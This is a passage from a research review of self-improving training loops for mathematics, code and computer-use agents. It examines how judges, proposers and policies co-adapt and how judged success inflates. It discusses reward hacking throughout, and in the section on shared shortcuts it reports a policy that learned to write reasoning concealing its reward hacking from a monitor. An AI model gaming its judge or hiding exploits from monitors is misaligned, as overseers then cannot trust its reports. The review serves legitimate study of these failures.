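However, a best score doesn't show whether performance declines later, and these methods are mainly meant to prevent a late decline. In Li and colleagues' experiments, R-Diverse was still improving in the fifth round, when it scored 52.6, while R-Zero had dropped to 42.9, close to its starting score. Over ten rounds of R-Quest, removing the novelty check caused a mild decline that left the model above its starting score. Removing the validity check caused a late collapse, even with the novelty check still active.

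A novelty reward cannot detect a flawed question, and may favour one that is flawed in an unusual way. R-Diverse instructs its coding model to guess what a flawed question was meant to ask rather than report the flaw. The question then gets a program like any other and can count as new.

It is less clear whether a proposer needs a memory of earlier rounds. Li and colleagues found that removing R-Diverse's memory lowered its average by 3.0 points, but the memory also supplies old questions for the policy to practise again. GPT-4o, instructed to count doubtful cases as duplicates, classed 71% of R-Zero's questions as duplicates of earlier ones at the start of that comparison and 84% at the end. R-Diverse's share fell, but only from 59% to 53%. R-Quest held its gains for ten rounds while comparing questions only within a batch. It could have returned to old question types in every round, but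 it kept any single type from dominating.

Prism carries information from earlier rounds in its group counts, which gradually give older visits less weight. It also moves the difficulty target, with a reward that peaks when 75% of the answers agree and is zero below 50% or above 90%. At 50% agreement, the reward is three eighths of its peak, before any bonus for a rare group. This should lower the reward for vague questions, since their answers less often reach 75% agreement, but it doesn't help when the policy gives the same wrong answer most of the time.

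Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 groups, compared with 65 for R-Zero. The same groups defined the reward, so the wider coverage mainly confirms that the proposer learned to increase its reward. On the 500-problem MATH-500 benchmark, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, a difference of seven problems. Part of that gain came from restarting the proposer from the latest policy in each round. The novelty bonus alone added 0.9 points.

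Too much pressure for novelty can lower accuracy. Prism clearly beat R-Zero only at the bonus weight Mishra chose, and did worse than R-Zero when the weight was much smaller or larger. In R-Quest, raising the number of comparisons from eight to sixteen cut the five largest problem types' share of fourth-round problems from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the policy scored lower in mathematics throughout. *Questioning the Questions* suggests that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the policy could still have learned from.

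## Whether a judge can be retrained without outside labels

*Cooper*, ECHO and *RLAnything* depended on correct labels from outside the loop, which are hard to get for newly invented desktop tasks. Two systems try to train the judge using a signal from inside the loop instead.

### Pairs with an assumed order

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a proposer, a policy and a judge together on open-ended requests, such as writing an email or planning a trip, with some mathematics and code. The judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which is the policy's reward. The proposer earns 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition. The judge then trains on pairs of answers to the same request. Its own scores don't decide which answer in a pair is better. The system assumes an order from how the answers were made:

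- The policy's answer beats the proposer's, because training rewards the policy for good answers and the proposer only for hard requests.
- A divided answer beats the policy's ordinary one. The proposer splits the request into three to five parts, the policy answers each part, and the proposer combines the results.

The judge is trained with the same loss as in *Cooper*, which teaches it to score the supposedly better answer further above the other. It trains for eight steps each round, on a total of 512 pairs split evenly between the two types.

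The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for ten rounds, and its scores were still rising at the end. The checkable benchmarks below cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. Other language models graded the open-ended benchmarks.

| Training | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
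| J-Zero, no divided answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, no policy-over-proposer pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, full system | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, the policy kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. It still achieved 82% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so updating the judge mattered more for tasks whose answers no program could check.

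Chu and colleagues explain the plateau as a ceiling set by the frozen judge's ability. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge took the policy to 19.6 on open-ended tasks, while the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge in the table took it to only 16.4. Updating helped both judges, but the benefit may come from something other than a higher ceiling. The whole method did much less for a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, which gained 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

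J-Zero's loop used no outside labels, but its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preferences curated by people and AI models. J-Zero is therefore evidence that a loop can adapt a good judge, but it provides little evidence about whether a loop could create one.

### When the assumed order is wrong

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every training pair. In the first round, it chose the policy's answer over the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but the divided answer over the ordinary one only 21.1% of the time. With equal numbers of each type of pair, about 54.5% of all labels were right, little better than chance. Divided answers lost most comparisons until the fourth round and later won 70% to 80%, while the policy's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

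The judge kept working through three rounds in which most of the labels on half its data were wrong. This may be partly because it was already good and each round changed it only slightly. Leaving out the divided answers altogether made the final policy worse, so including them helped more in later rounds than it hurt in the early ones. A run that introduced them only in the fourth round would show how much they hurt.

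Dividing a task helps when the parts are much easier than the whole. If the policy gets each of five parts right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all five right 59% of the time. Dividing the task then beats a single attempt only if the policy completes the whole task less than 59% of the time, unless the proposer corrects mistakes while combining the parts. Desktop tasks make such corrections harder because the parts usually change the same file, so a wrong formula in the second step can spoil the third.

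The policy's advantage over the proposer can disappear on tasks that neither can do. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline in this advantage to increasingly hard requests, on which both give weak answers. If a request is impossible, neither answer is right, and training on the pair teaches the judge to favour whatever else distinguishes the policy's answers. Those differences could include habits the policy picked up by exploiting the same judge.

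### A judge rewarded only for its format

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use a single 3-billion-parameter model for all three roles. The judge reads a question and an answer, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 reserved for answers containing an error. Half of the policy's reward is this score and half is for putting the answer in the required tags. The proposer's reward gives equal weight to the judge's opinion of the question, the policy's failure on it and correct formatting. The judge's own reward depends only on format:

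- 1 if its output contains exactly one properly marked score
- 0.5 if it contains more than one
- 0 otherwise

A judge earns full reward even if it gives every answer a 10 or gives correct answers a 1. The design therefore relies on the model judging well at the start and continuing to do so as training changes the weights that all three roles share.

Training that started from 16 questions the model had written raised the model's average on 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 58.5. With 967 human-written questions and no answers, the best version reached 59.9. Chen and colleagues report improvement over more than 250 training steps and credit it partly to a filter that keeps out questions the judge rates below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the filter lowered the best score to 56.2.

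Turning off the judge's training lowered the score from 59.9 to 57.2, but this is weak evidence that the judge had learned to judge better. The judge shares its weights with the other roles, so their updates still changed it. Training on format could also help by making more of the judge's scores readable, since the system uses a neutral reward when it can't find a score. In another run, removing the format reward lowered the benchmark score by only 0.4 points. If that run also removed the judge's format reward, the judge had nothing left to learn from, and the larger loss from turning off its training is hard to explain. The experiments measured the model's benchmark scores, not the accuracy of its verdicts.

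*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging improves as a by-product of other training. It trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to rank answers. The base model scored 57.2 on RewardBench, a test of judging. Training on checkable reasoning problems and on open-ended requests that the model graded itself raised the score to 62.4. When outside preference data replaced the reasoning problems, the score reached 84.7. A model that has already had instruction training, like the one in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, starts as a better judge, so it may depend less on outside preference data.

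### How a judge and policy can share a shortcut

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that mutual adaptation can make a judge's blind spots permanent. Any judge gives the same score to some attempts that differ in quality. Training pushes the policy toward the lowest-effort attempts that score well, and a judge retrained on the policy's output may come to treat those attempts as normal. They cite the result from *URPO* and conclude that human preference data is strictly necessary. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the result comes from one base model and measures poor judging, not a collapse.

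A shared shortcut could form in J-Zero even if every label were right. Suppose the policy half-sorts the sales table, and the proposer, which has no practice with spreadsheets, leaves it unsorted. Labeling the half-sorted table as better is defensible, and training on that label raises the judge's score for half-sorted tables. The divided attempt may also end up half-sorted, since the same policy does the sorting. If so, neither pair contains a correctly sorted table, and the judge never learns to prefer one. Its scores for the policy can then rise each round while true success stays the same. An audit that checks only whether the labels are right, like the one with Claude, would miss this problem.

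The survey also describes a model that was good at detecting reward hacking in coding environments by reading the policy's written reasoning. Once training rewarded the policy for satisfying this monitor, the policy learned to write reasoning that concealed its reward hacking, and the hacking continued.

### A measured analogue: skill banks

No experiment has measured how much a policy comes to depend on a judge that trained alongside it. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) measured a similar dependence on skill banks, collections of written instructions that an agent consults while it works. A skill bank advises the agent rather than scoring its results, but in both cases the policy trains with a component that changes to suit it.

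The study took policies from four training methods (SkillRL, ReSkill, Evolving-RL and ARISE) and had a language model edit the skills each policy had trained with. The first edit reworded the skills without changing their meaning, the second left out steps or added irrelevant ones, and the third replaced the strategy with a wrong one. The last column gives the share of the bank's benefit that the worst edit removed.

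| Environment and method | No skills | Original skills | Worst edit | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household game, SkillRL | 74.5% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 71% |
| Household game, ReSkill | 63.3% | 76.9% | 64.3% | 93% |
| Shopping, SkillRL | 45.9% | 52.4% | 47.4% | 77% |
| Science simulator, ReSkill | 34.2% | 50.3% | 39.4% | 68% |
| Web tasks, Evolving-RL | 15.8% | 25.2% | 20.3% | 52% |
| Mathematics, ARISE | 75.3% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 54% |

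Worst-case success was 5 to 13 points below the original score. In three of the six settings, the edit that only changed the wording did the most harm. In five of the six, sensitivity to at least one kind of edit also grew significantly during training.

Feng and colleagues trace the problem to a rule, used in some form by all the methods, that keeps a change to the skills only if it helps the current policy. They prove that under an idealized version of this rule, no candidate edit can improve the final policy's score. All 18 combinations of edit and setting matched this prediction. Under similar assumptions, selecting changes that make things harder for the policy reduces its sensitivity instead.

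The comparison with judges has limits. The success rates with the original skills measured real successes, whereas a judge's high scores may be false. The policy can also be used without the judge after training, so dependence on the judge's wording matters only if it has distorted what the policy learned. A developer could still run a similar test by rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and rescoring the final policy's attempts. A large drop in scores would suggest that the policy had learned the judge's particular phrasing.

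### Updates that make the judge harder to please

If the problem comes from the judge favouring the current policy, the judge could instead train against it. Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend making the two opponents, with the judge repeatedly adapting to the policy's latest exploits. J-Zero does this only in part, because the policy's ordinary answer is the losing one in its divided-answer pairs but the winning one in its other pairs.

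Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule in HarnessRL, a system for medical, scientific and creative writing tasks. The judge is a frozen 31-billion-parameter model that scores answers against written criteria, and only the criteria change. When a criterion appears to reward a superficial feature, the system proposes a revision and rescores the policy's recent answers. It accepts the revision only if the answers' average score falls by a moderate amount and the new criterion still distinguishes between answers.

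To check whether the rewards tracked quality, the study had Claude Sonnet 5 rank answers independently and did not use its rankings in training. At the end of training with fixed criteria, the rewards and Claude's rankings agreed on the order of 38.4% of answer pairs. With HarnessRL, they agreed on 48.9%. In another 27.2% of pairs, one answer had a higher reward but Claude ranked the other higher or the two equal, and in the rest both answers had the same reward. Claude's rankings matched those of two human annotators well, so the improvement is probably real.

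HarnessRL also changed which tasks the policy practised and what hints it received, so the revised criteria don't account for all of the 10.5 points. A comparison method that revised only the criteria reached about 44%. No person labelled answers during training, but the initial criteria came from public datasets, some with input from physicians. The model that revised them was also far larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The result is therefore good evidence that a strong outside model can repair its own criteria during training, but weaker evidence about a loop in which the proposer, judge and policy all start from one small model.

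### Comparing ways to refresh a judge

**Fresh human labels** have the best experimental support, although the most careful test simulated the humans. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and retrained much smaller judges on its preferences for four rounds. After one round, a policy that had moved far from its starting point scored below zero with the simulated humans, but after four rounds, policies that had moved equally far scored above zero. Retraining on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap between the judge's scores and the simulated humans' never closed.

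Policies that continued training from an over-optimized checkpoint rarely recovered, even with a better judge. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable option. For agents that train continuously, updating the judge late may therefore require discarding some of the policy's progress.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a smaller test with real experts. In its system, VeriFine, an agent edits the criteria a judge uses to score reasoning about driving and asks experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's reasoning score rose from 68 to 83 with matched training budgets. Asking people only about disputed cases could save a lot of labelling, but it would miss any error that the agent and the judge share.

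**Slow updates** are mostly untested. A moving average would blend each new judge with earlier ones so that the reward changes gradually. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains chemistry models, leaves this to future work and keeps its judge frozen. The closest test is again by Wolf and colleagues, who averaged the weights of the judges from all rounds. Averaging did about as well as using the latest judge alone and worse than pooling the labels. It also keeps any blind spot that all the earlier judges share.

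A frozen copy of the old judge can't correct the new one, but it can show what has changed. *JET* (2026), which improves the programs that run an agent rather than its weights, scored the same attempts with an updated judge and a fixed one. The updated judge's error was about 24% lower on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. A developer who looked only at the average could adopt a judge that had become worse at recognising failure, which a policy can exploit. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) similarly proposes repeating a safety judge's offline tests after each version change and keeping the old decision threshold only if the new version still meets the original standard.

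**Replacing the judge with a different model** should remove errors peculiar to the old judge, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of different language-model judges. If two judges each accept 10% of failures and their errors have that correlation, the replacement would accept about 29% of the failures that the original accepted, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The overlap could be much larger if the policy has learned to exploit a weakness common among judges, for example by writing confident reports. None of these experiments replaced the judge partway through training to see whether an exploit survived.

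### An experiment with two sources of labels

Three runs of J-Zero's loop could show whether outside labels are necessary. One would train the judge on the assumed orderings, another would train it on the same pairs labeled by people, and the third would keep it frozen. If people agreed with Claude's audit, they would reverse about 230 of the 512 labels in the first round and about 150 in the last.

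A fourth run is needed because the labels may be correct but the comparisons wrong. In that run, people would label pairs of the policy's own attempts at the same task, including attempts the judge scores highly. If this run did better than the one with corrected labels, the problem would be that J-Zero's pairs don't cover the errors the judge misses.

After every round, people would compare the policies' answers on held-out human tasks without knowing which run produced each answer. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes about 800 comparisons. If people rated the run with assumed orderings as highly as those with human labels for ten rounds, outside labels would be unnecessary in that setting. If the judge's scores in the run with assumed orderings kept rising while the human ratings stalled, the judge and policy would have settled on a shared shortcut.

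The same experiment on desktop tasks would take far more labelling time. Labelling took 47 minutes per attempt in *OSReward*, so labelling both attempts in 512 pairs would take about 800 hours per round. Executable checkers would therefore have to supply most of the outside labels.

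## Whether collapses seen in mathematics and code also occur in computer use

The clearest collapses of whole training loops are in mathematics and code, such as R-Zero's late decline and Pu and colleagues' ungated Python runs. Computer-use papers report nothing comparable, but their loops work differently and usually stop earlier. One part of the problem also occurs on the desktop, where an agent can raise its judge's score much faster than its real success.

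### How the settings differ

Most computer-use loops prompt the proposer and train only the policy. This should make drift less likely, because no reward pushes the proposer toward tasks with unreliable verdicts. A prompted proposer can still write a narrow range of tasks. *SEAgent* (2025), a desktop system described below, compared its proposer with NNetNav's method, which lets an agent explore a program and then writes instructions to fit what the agent did. Both used the same language model to write tasks. NNetNav's method worked well in the code editor VS Code but tended to produce many similar tasks. In Celestia, an astronomy program the proposer knew less well, agents trained on NNetNav's tasks completed none of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9% for agents trained on SEAgent's tasks.

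Computer-use loops also run for fewer rounds, partly because desktop sessions are slow. Errors have less time to build up in a short run, so published results are less likely to show drift. The absence of drift in these results is weak evidence that the same loops would remain stable if they ran longer. *ComputerRL* identifies instability during extended training as an obstacle to scaling up desktop reinforcement learning.

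Tying tasks to real software should slow the narrowing of the curriculum, because the program's menus, files and error messages give the proposer information from outside the models. But desktop tasks have more parts that can go wrong than mathematics questions do. Lv and colleagues generated over 24,000 candidate tasks for OSWorld, and nearly 3,000 of them, about one in eight, passed every filter. Some of the rest were valid but unsuitable for training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that real interfaces also change through updates and redesigns. A checker that works today may therefore fail after the next update.

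How success is judged probably matters most. A checker that reads the saved file makes drift less likely, since the agent has to change the file to earn a reward. A judge that reads screenshots makes drift more likely, because screenshots omit much of the computer's state and the judge can misread what they do show. In *VeriCUA*, Wang and colleagues found that CUAJudge, the judge used in ACuRL, was right about 83.4% of OSWorld attempts but only 63.4% of those in the hard subset of *OSReward*. The accuracy of their own judge, which can inspect the environment for more evidence, fell from 86.3% to 70.4%.

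Better judging has also improved a phone agent. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) notes that its judge could give different verdicts on the same attempt, and that training kept reinforcing attempts that the judge had mistakenly scored highly. The developers replaced a single overall verdict with several conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and had the judge assess every attempt five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report attributes the gain to measuring the same goal more accurately, but the change also made the judge stricter. Under the old rules, an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions, so some of the gain may have come from fewer false positives.

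### Judged and real success on the desktop

*SeekJudge* (2026) measured how far the judged success of a policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, can diverge from its real success. A judge supplied the reward in each run, while OSWorld's checkers scored the same attempts without affecting training. The table shows the average change in percentage points over 75 training steps in three applications.

| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in judged success | Rise in success according to the checkers | Difference |
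|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Random errors at a constant rate can't explain the first row, because under the formula for judged success, a judge with fixed error rates never shows a larger gain than the real one. At least 25 points of CUAJudge's 30.1-point gain must therefore come from a change in its error rates, most likely a rise in false positives. Near misses probably don't explain most of the difference, because the agent improved by only about five points.

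This result weakens the case for a fixed judge, because CUAJudge is the judge that passed human audits in ACuRL. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the policies and tasks differed. *SeekJudge* also promotes a competing judge, and its version of CUAJudge may not have performed as well as the original. Even so, good audit results in one loop evidently don't guarantee that the same judge design will be reliable in another.

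The policy trained with CUAJudge still improved slightly, so the inflated scores did not amount to a collapse. OSWorld's tasks were ready-made, so there was also no proposer to respond to those scores. In a loop that sets difficulty by pass rate, such scores could make the tasks harder too soon.

### WebRL

*WEBRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early web loop that combined a proposer, a policy and a trained judge. It trained open models over eight phases on five self-hosted websites from WebArena. In each phase, GPT-4o wrote new instructions based on ones the policy had failed to carry out. For example, after the policy failed to find the order quantities in a shop's sales report, GPT-4o wrote a clearer version of the instruction that specified yearly intervals.

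New instructions must pass two filters. A critic, a network that predicts the policy's reward, scores each instruction from the starting page, and the system keeps those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o then removes tasks that the websites can't support, using a prompt that the researchers based on their own review of impossible tasks. This leaves 500 new instructions in each phase.

The judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the code of the final page. Qi and colleagues trained it on 12,200 examples labelled by the benchmark's reward functions, then kept it fixed. It correctly judged 80.8% of the benchmark's test attempts and 79.4% of 100 attempts that people had labelled. These figures don't show how many of its errors were false positives.

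The loop improved the agent despite these errors. On 165 human-verified tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. Imitating human demonstrations had already raised it to 20.6%, so the loop added about 22 percentage points. Training only on the first phase's instructions led to slower progress and a lower final score, which suggests that the new tasks helped.

Qi and colleagues report that training became unstable when they removed parts of the system. Without a store of earlier successes to practise on, the policy got worse over successive phases. When they also removed the penalty for moving away from the previous phase's policy, the policy stayed below its starting score. They attribute these declines to forgetting. In the full system, success on the map site rose and then fell, and they suspect that improving on other sites made the policy worse on this one.

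A decline in a computer-use loop isn't necessarily a co-adaptation failure, because forgetting can lower scores even if every verdict is correct. Judge errors could still have contributed, since the store of successes contains whatever the judge accepted. These errors also affect the curriculum, because a false positive removes a task from the list of failures. The critic learns from the same verdicts, but its upper limit of 0.75 provides some protection because it tends to exclude tasks the judge almost always accepts.

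### SEAgent

*SEAgent* applied this approach to desktop programs. Its proposer, Qwen2.5-72B, is not trained. It reads the judge's verdicts and descriptions of what changed on the screen, then uses them to update a written guide to the program and propose harder tasks. For instance, after the policy learns to add a rectangle to a slide, the proposer may ask for a green one with 50% transparency.

The judge is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that reads all the screenshots from an attempt and identifies the first wrong step. It learned from 860 attempts in Chrome that GPT-4o had assessed. The developers kept only assessments whose verdict matched OSWorld's checkers. The judge then stayed fixed while the policy learned to repeat the steps marked correct and avoid those marked wrong.

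*SEAgent* trained a separate UI-TARS-7B agent for each of five programs, and over three phases the success rate on OSWorld tasks in those programs rose from 11.3% to 32.2%. A single agent that learned from the five specialists and then trained further reached 34.5%. *SEAgent* stopped at three phases because the gains levelled off after that.

The judge made many mistakes on OSWorld attempts in office and professional software, where only 69.3% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. An untrained 72-billion-parameter judge was far worse, at 26% to 32% depending on how many screenshots it saw. The choice of judge had a large effect on training in VS Code:

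| Judge | Success before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Trained, 7 billion parameters | 13.0% | 23.2% | 34.8% |

The declines with the untrained judge are too small to count as a collapse. The percentages match 23 tasks attempted three times each, so successes fell from nine out of 69 attempts to seven or eight. The lack of improvement is much clearer, because GRPO with the trained judge reached 24 successes. A poor judge can therefore stop a desktop agent from learning without causing the large drop that Pu and colleagues saw in Python.

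The initial policy completed only 11.3% of the OSWorld tasks, while the judge accepted a much larger share of attempts at the proposer's tasks. Adding up the reported counts for the five programs gives judged success rates of 70% on the initial tasks, then 76%, 77% and 66% on later sets. The difference is weak evidence of leniency because many of the proposer's tasks were elementary, such as creating a file with a given name. The judge's published accuracy was measured on benchmark tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from easy tasks and how much from lenient verdicts.

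### EvoCUA-1.5

*EvoCUA* (2026) replaces the model judge with an executable checker generated together with each task. After a short first stage of training on about 1,000 recorded attempts, the policy repeatedly learns from its successes and errors. The system produces more tasks in areas where the policy does badly.

*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extended this to online training, in which the policy learns continually from new attempts. Its curriculum combines tasks of suitable difficulty, earlier successes on hard tasks and a controlled number of impossible tasks. Practice on impossible tasks may help prevent the loss of correct refusals seen in *ZeroGUI*. The policy reached 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified.

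Training only the policy on executable checks still leaves practical problems that can disrupt a run, even if the checks are always right. Huang and colleagues mention rewards that arrive only at the end of an attempt, attempts of very different lengths and slow responses from the software. Their methods for handling these problems made training more stable.

EvoCUA-1.5's success doesn't conflict with the collapses in Python, because EvoCUA-1.5, with its filtered tasks and executable checks, resembles the gated, grounded Python runs that succeeded. The closest desktop equivalent of the collapsed runs would be a loop with unfiltered tasks and no reliable check on the results.

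### The loops compared

The table includes R-Zero for contrast. An independent check means an assessment that doesn't rely on the rewards used in training.

| Loop | Roles trained | Source of verdicts | Rounds | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Policy | Model trained beforehand, then fixed | 8 | 165 human-verified tasks and 100 human-labelled attempts |
| ZeroGUI | Policy | Prompted model, four unanimous votes | 2 stages | OSWorld's checkers and a human-labelled sample |
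| SEAgent | Policy | Model trained beforehand, then fixed | 3 | OSWorld's checkers in five programs |
| ACuRL | Policy | Prompted model that cites evidence | 3 with human audits | Benchmark checkers and 96 human-checked attempts per round |
| RLAnything | Policy and judge, with adapted tasks | Executable checkers plus a trained step judge | Many short rounds | 139 held-out OSWorld tasks |
| EvoCUA-1.5 | Policy | Executable checkers | Continuous online training | OSWorld-Verified |
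| R-Zero (mathematics) | Policy and proposer | Majority vote of the policy's answers | Up to 10 | Mathematics benchmarks |

The computer-use loops in the table either keep the judge fixed or tie its training to executable checkers. None trains the proposer or rewards the policy merely for agreement among its own outputs. R-Zero does both, so its decline is a poor guide to how these systems would behave over ten rounds. It is more relevant to future systems that remove the checkers and train every role.

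### Changing tasks and checkers together for evaluation

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that changes tasks and checkers together but doesn't train the agents. GPT-5.5 started with 100 OSWorld tasks and developed harder and more varied versions over four rounds. Five agents attempted every version. Results from three guided the next round, while the other two served only as a comparison.

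When an attempt fails, the cause may be the agent, an impossible task, a faulty checker or a virtual machine that didn't start properly. A training loop usually gives all of these a reward of zero. For its diagnostic tests, the new system sorts the results into groups:

- **Clean results** are passes, partial passes and failures on a valid task with a working checker.
- **Censored results** are attempts that score zero and use all 50 permitted steps, since the agent may simply have run out of steps.
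- **Confounded results** come from tasks in which something other than the skill under test could have decided the outcome.
- **Invalid results** have a broken setup, an infeasible task, or a missing score or checker.

The system counts only clean results toward an agent's measured abilities. When a result is unclear, the system simplifies the task, repeats it or removes the complication. When developing the shared benchmark, it also compares several agents on the same task, so that it doesn't choose what to do next based on a failure peculiar to one agent.

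The checkers also have safeguards. For every requirement in a revised task, the system keeps, changes, removes or adds a check. As in *CUA-Gym*, separate agents produce the finished example and the checker, which must distinguish that example from the starting state. Here the two agents also review each other's work, and the system records any requirement it can't inspect.

The agents' average score fell from 60.6 in the first revised round to 47.5 in the fourth, and the average attempt grew from 27 to 39 steps. The two comparison agents declined similarly, so the new tasks were not just hard for the agents that had guided them. To test whether faulty checkers explained the lower scores, Wang and colleagues had people review 400 attempts by Kimi-K2.6. The reviewers agreed with the checkers on 84% of them, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds.

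They treat the rising agreement as evidence that the checkers did not drift. This is useful but not conclusive, because agreement can also rise when a larger share of attempts clearly fail. On the shared benchmark, Kimi's rate of full marks fell from 41% to 19% between the first and fourth revised rounds. In the diagnostic tests, the checkers covered 92.5% of the tasks' requirements, so an agent could violate one of the remaining requirements and still get full marks. No policy trained on these scores, so none had the chance to learn to exploit the gaps.

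### What the absence of reported collapse means

A limited search found no published computer-use loop that trains the proposer, policy and judge over many rounds while people label verdicts in each round. RLAnything comes closest in what it trains, but its proposer is prompted rather than trained, and its outcome labels come from checkers rather than people. ACuRL includes human checks but trains only the policy. *EE-MCP* and *GSAR* generate training material automatically. *GSAR* shows a few examples of phone apps' main screens becoming more varied in later rounds, the opposite of curriculum collapse, but these don't establish a general trend.

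Imperfect judges and automatically written tasks can produce large gains. WebRL and SEAgent each added more than 20 points on benchmarks with independent checks, so any harm from their loops was smaller than the benefit over the reported runs. These results are much weaker evidence about longer training. SEAgent stopped at its third round, and R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model was also still improving in its third round. Rounds differ in length between systems, so this comparison can't predict when a desktop loop would decline.

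A single successful run also does not rule out an occasional collapse. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes its repeated runs as the first direct measurement of how reliable this kind of agent training is. If a loop collapsed in one run out of five, a paper with a single run would miss the problem 80% of the time. WebRL reports four runs with different random seeds, all of which finished with better results than the competing methods. At that collapse rate, all four runs would still succeed 41% of the time.

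## How human-written tasks and human audits detect a failing loop

Under any of the four views, the loop needs a measure of progress that doesn't come from its own judge. Suppose a judge that never rejects a real success accepts 60% of attempts in one round and 70% a few rounds later. In the first round, a fifth of the accepted attempts were failures, so true success was 48%. From the acceptance rate alone, the developer can't tell whether true success has since risen to 52.5%, because a quarter of accepted attempts are now failures, or fallen to 45.5%, because 35% are.

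Moya and colleagues derived that true success falls when a rising share of failures among accepted attempts removes more successes than the additional acceptances add. In the second case, the loss is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the gain is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so true success falls.

Real ability can rise at first and fall later. In a simulated choice problem, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of failures among accepted responses. With 10%, true success rose throughout the recorded period. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. Judged success rose in all three cases.

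### What the training record cannot reveal

More detailed logs of the same loop can't show whether the judge accepts what the user wants. Suppose two users give a spreadsheet agent the same instruction to sort a new column of percentages. One only wants the percentages in descending order, while the other also wants each percentage to stay beside its region. A judge that accepts tables in which only the new column was sorted gives the same verdicts for both users, so training produces the same updates, later attempts and logs. The judge has made no mistakes for the first user, but for the second it has accepted a failure each time it passed such a table.

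Moya and colleagues turn this into three results about the complete training record, which includes every task, attempt and verdict as well as the policy's weights and gradients:

- A monitor that reads only this record raises its alarm equally often whether or not the judge has accepted failures.
- Even if the developer knows that some accepted attempts are failures, no monitor can guarantee to identify them.
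- No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted failures without also risking real successes, because a change that removes failures for one user may remove successes for the other.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every definition of success compatible with the verdicts, but developers usually have more information than the verdicts. When the reward in *Cooper* jumped to nearly 1.0, a developer could have become suspicious because a small model was unlikely to have mastered the problems so suddenly. The proofs also assume that the judge and the tasks stay fixed. In a loop with a proposer, judged success is even harder to interpret because it can also rise when the tasks become easier.

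### Feeding audits back into training

Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a trusted label for an attempt that the judge accepted. They tested how useful audits are on a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to a table of rules and give a twelve-digit answer, but the judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint satisfied the judge.

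The correction uses the audited failures to estimate which change in the policy's weights would produce more accepted failures. It removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, then moves the weights in the opposite direction of what remains. If the acceptance rate keeps growing as before and accepted failures decline, real successes must increase.

| Training | Accepted by the judge | Correct | Audits per run |
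|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO, a quarter of them audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

All three trained policies finished with a judged success rate of about 99%, although one was almost always wrong and the other two were almost always right. A simpler correction without the removal step eventually did as well but took longer.

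The exploit was easy to find and correct in the experiment because there was one main shortcut, the model had already practised it before reinforcement learning, and a program supplied perfect labels automatically. On desktop tasks, a round of 96 attempts might contain 48 accepted ones, and auditing a quarter of those would take more than nine hours at *OSReward*'s 47 minutes each. Labels used for correction also become part of the training signal, so the developer needs other evidence to check the result.

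### Held-out human tasks measure ability

Held-out human-written tasks show whether the policy can do more than before. The tasks stay the same and the loop's judge does not score them, so neither an easier curriculum nor a lenient judge can raise the score.

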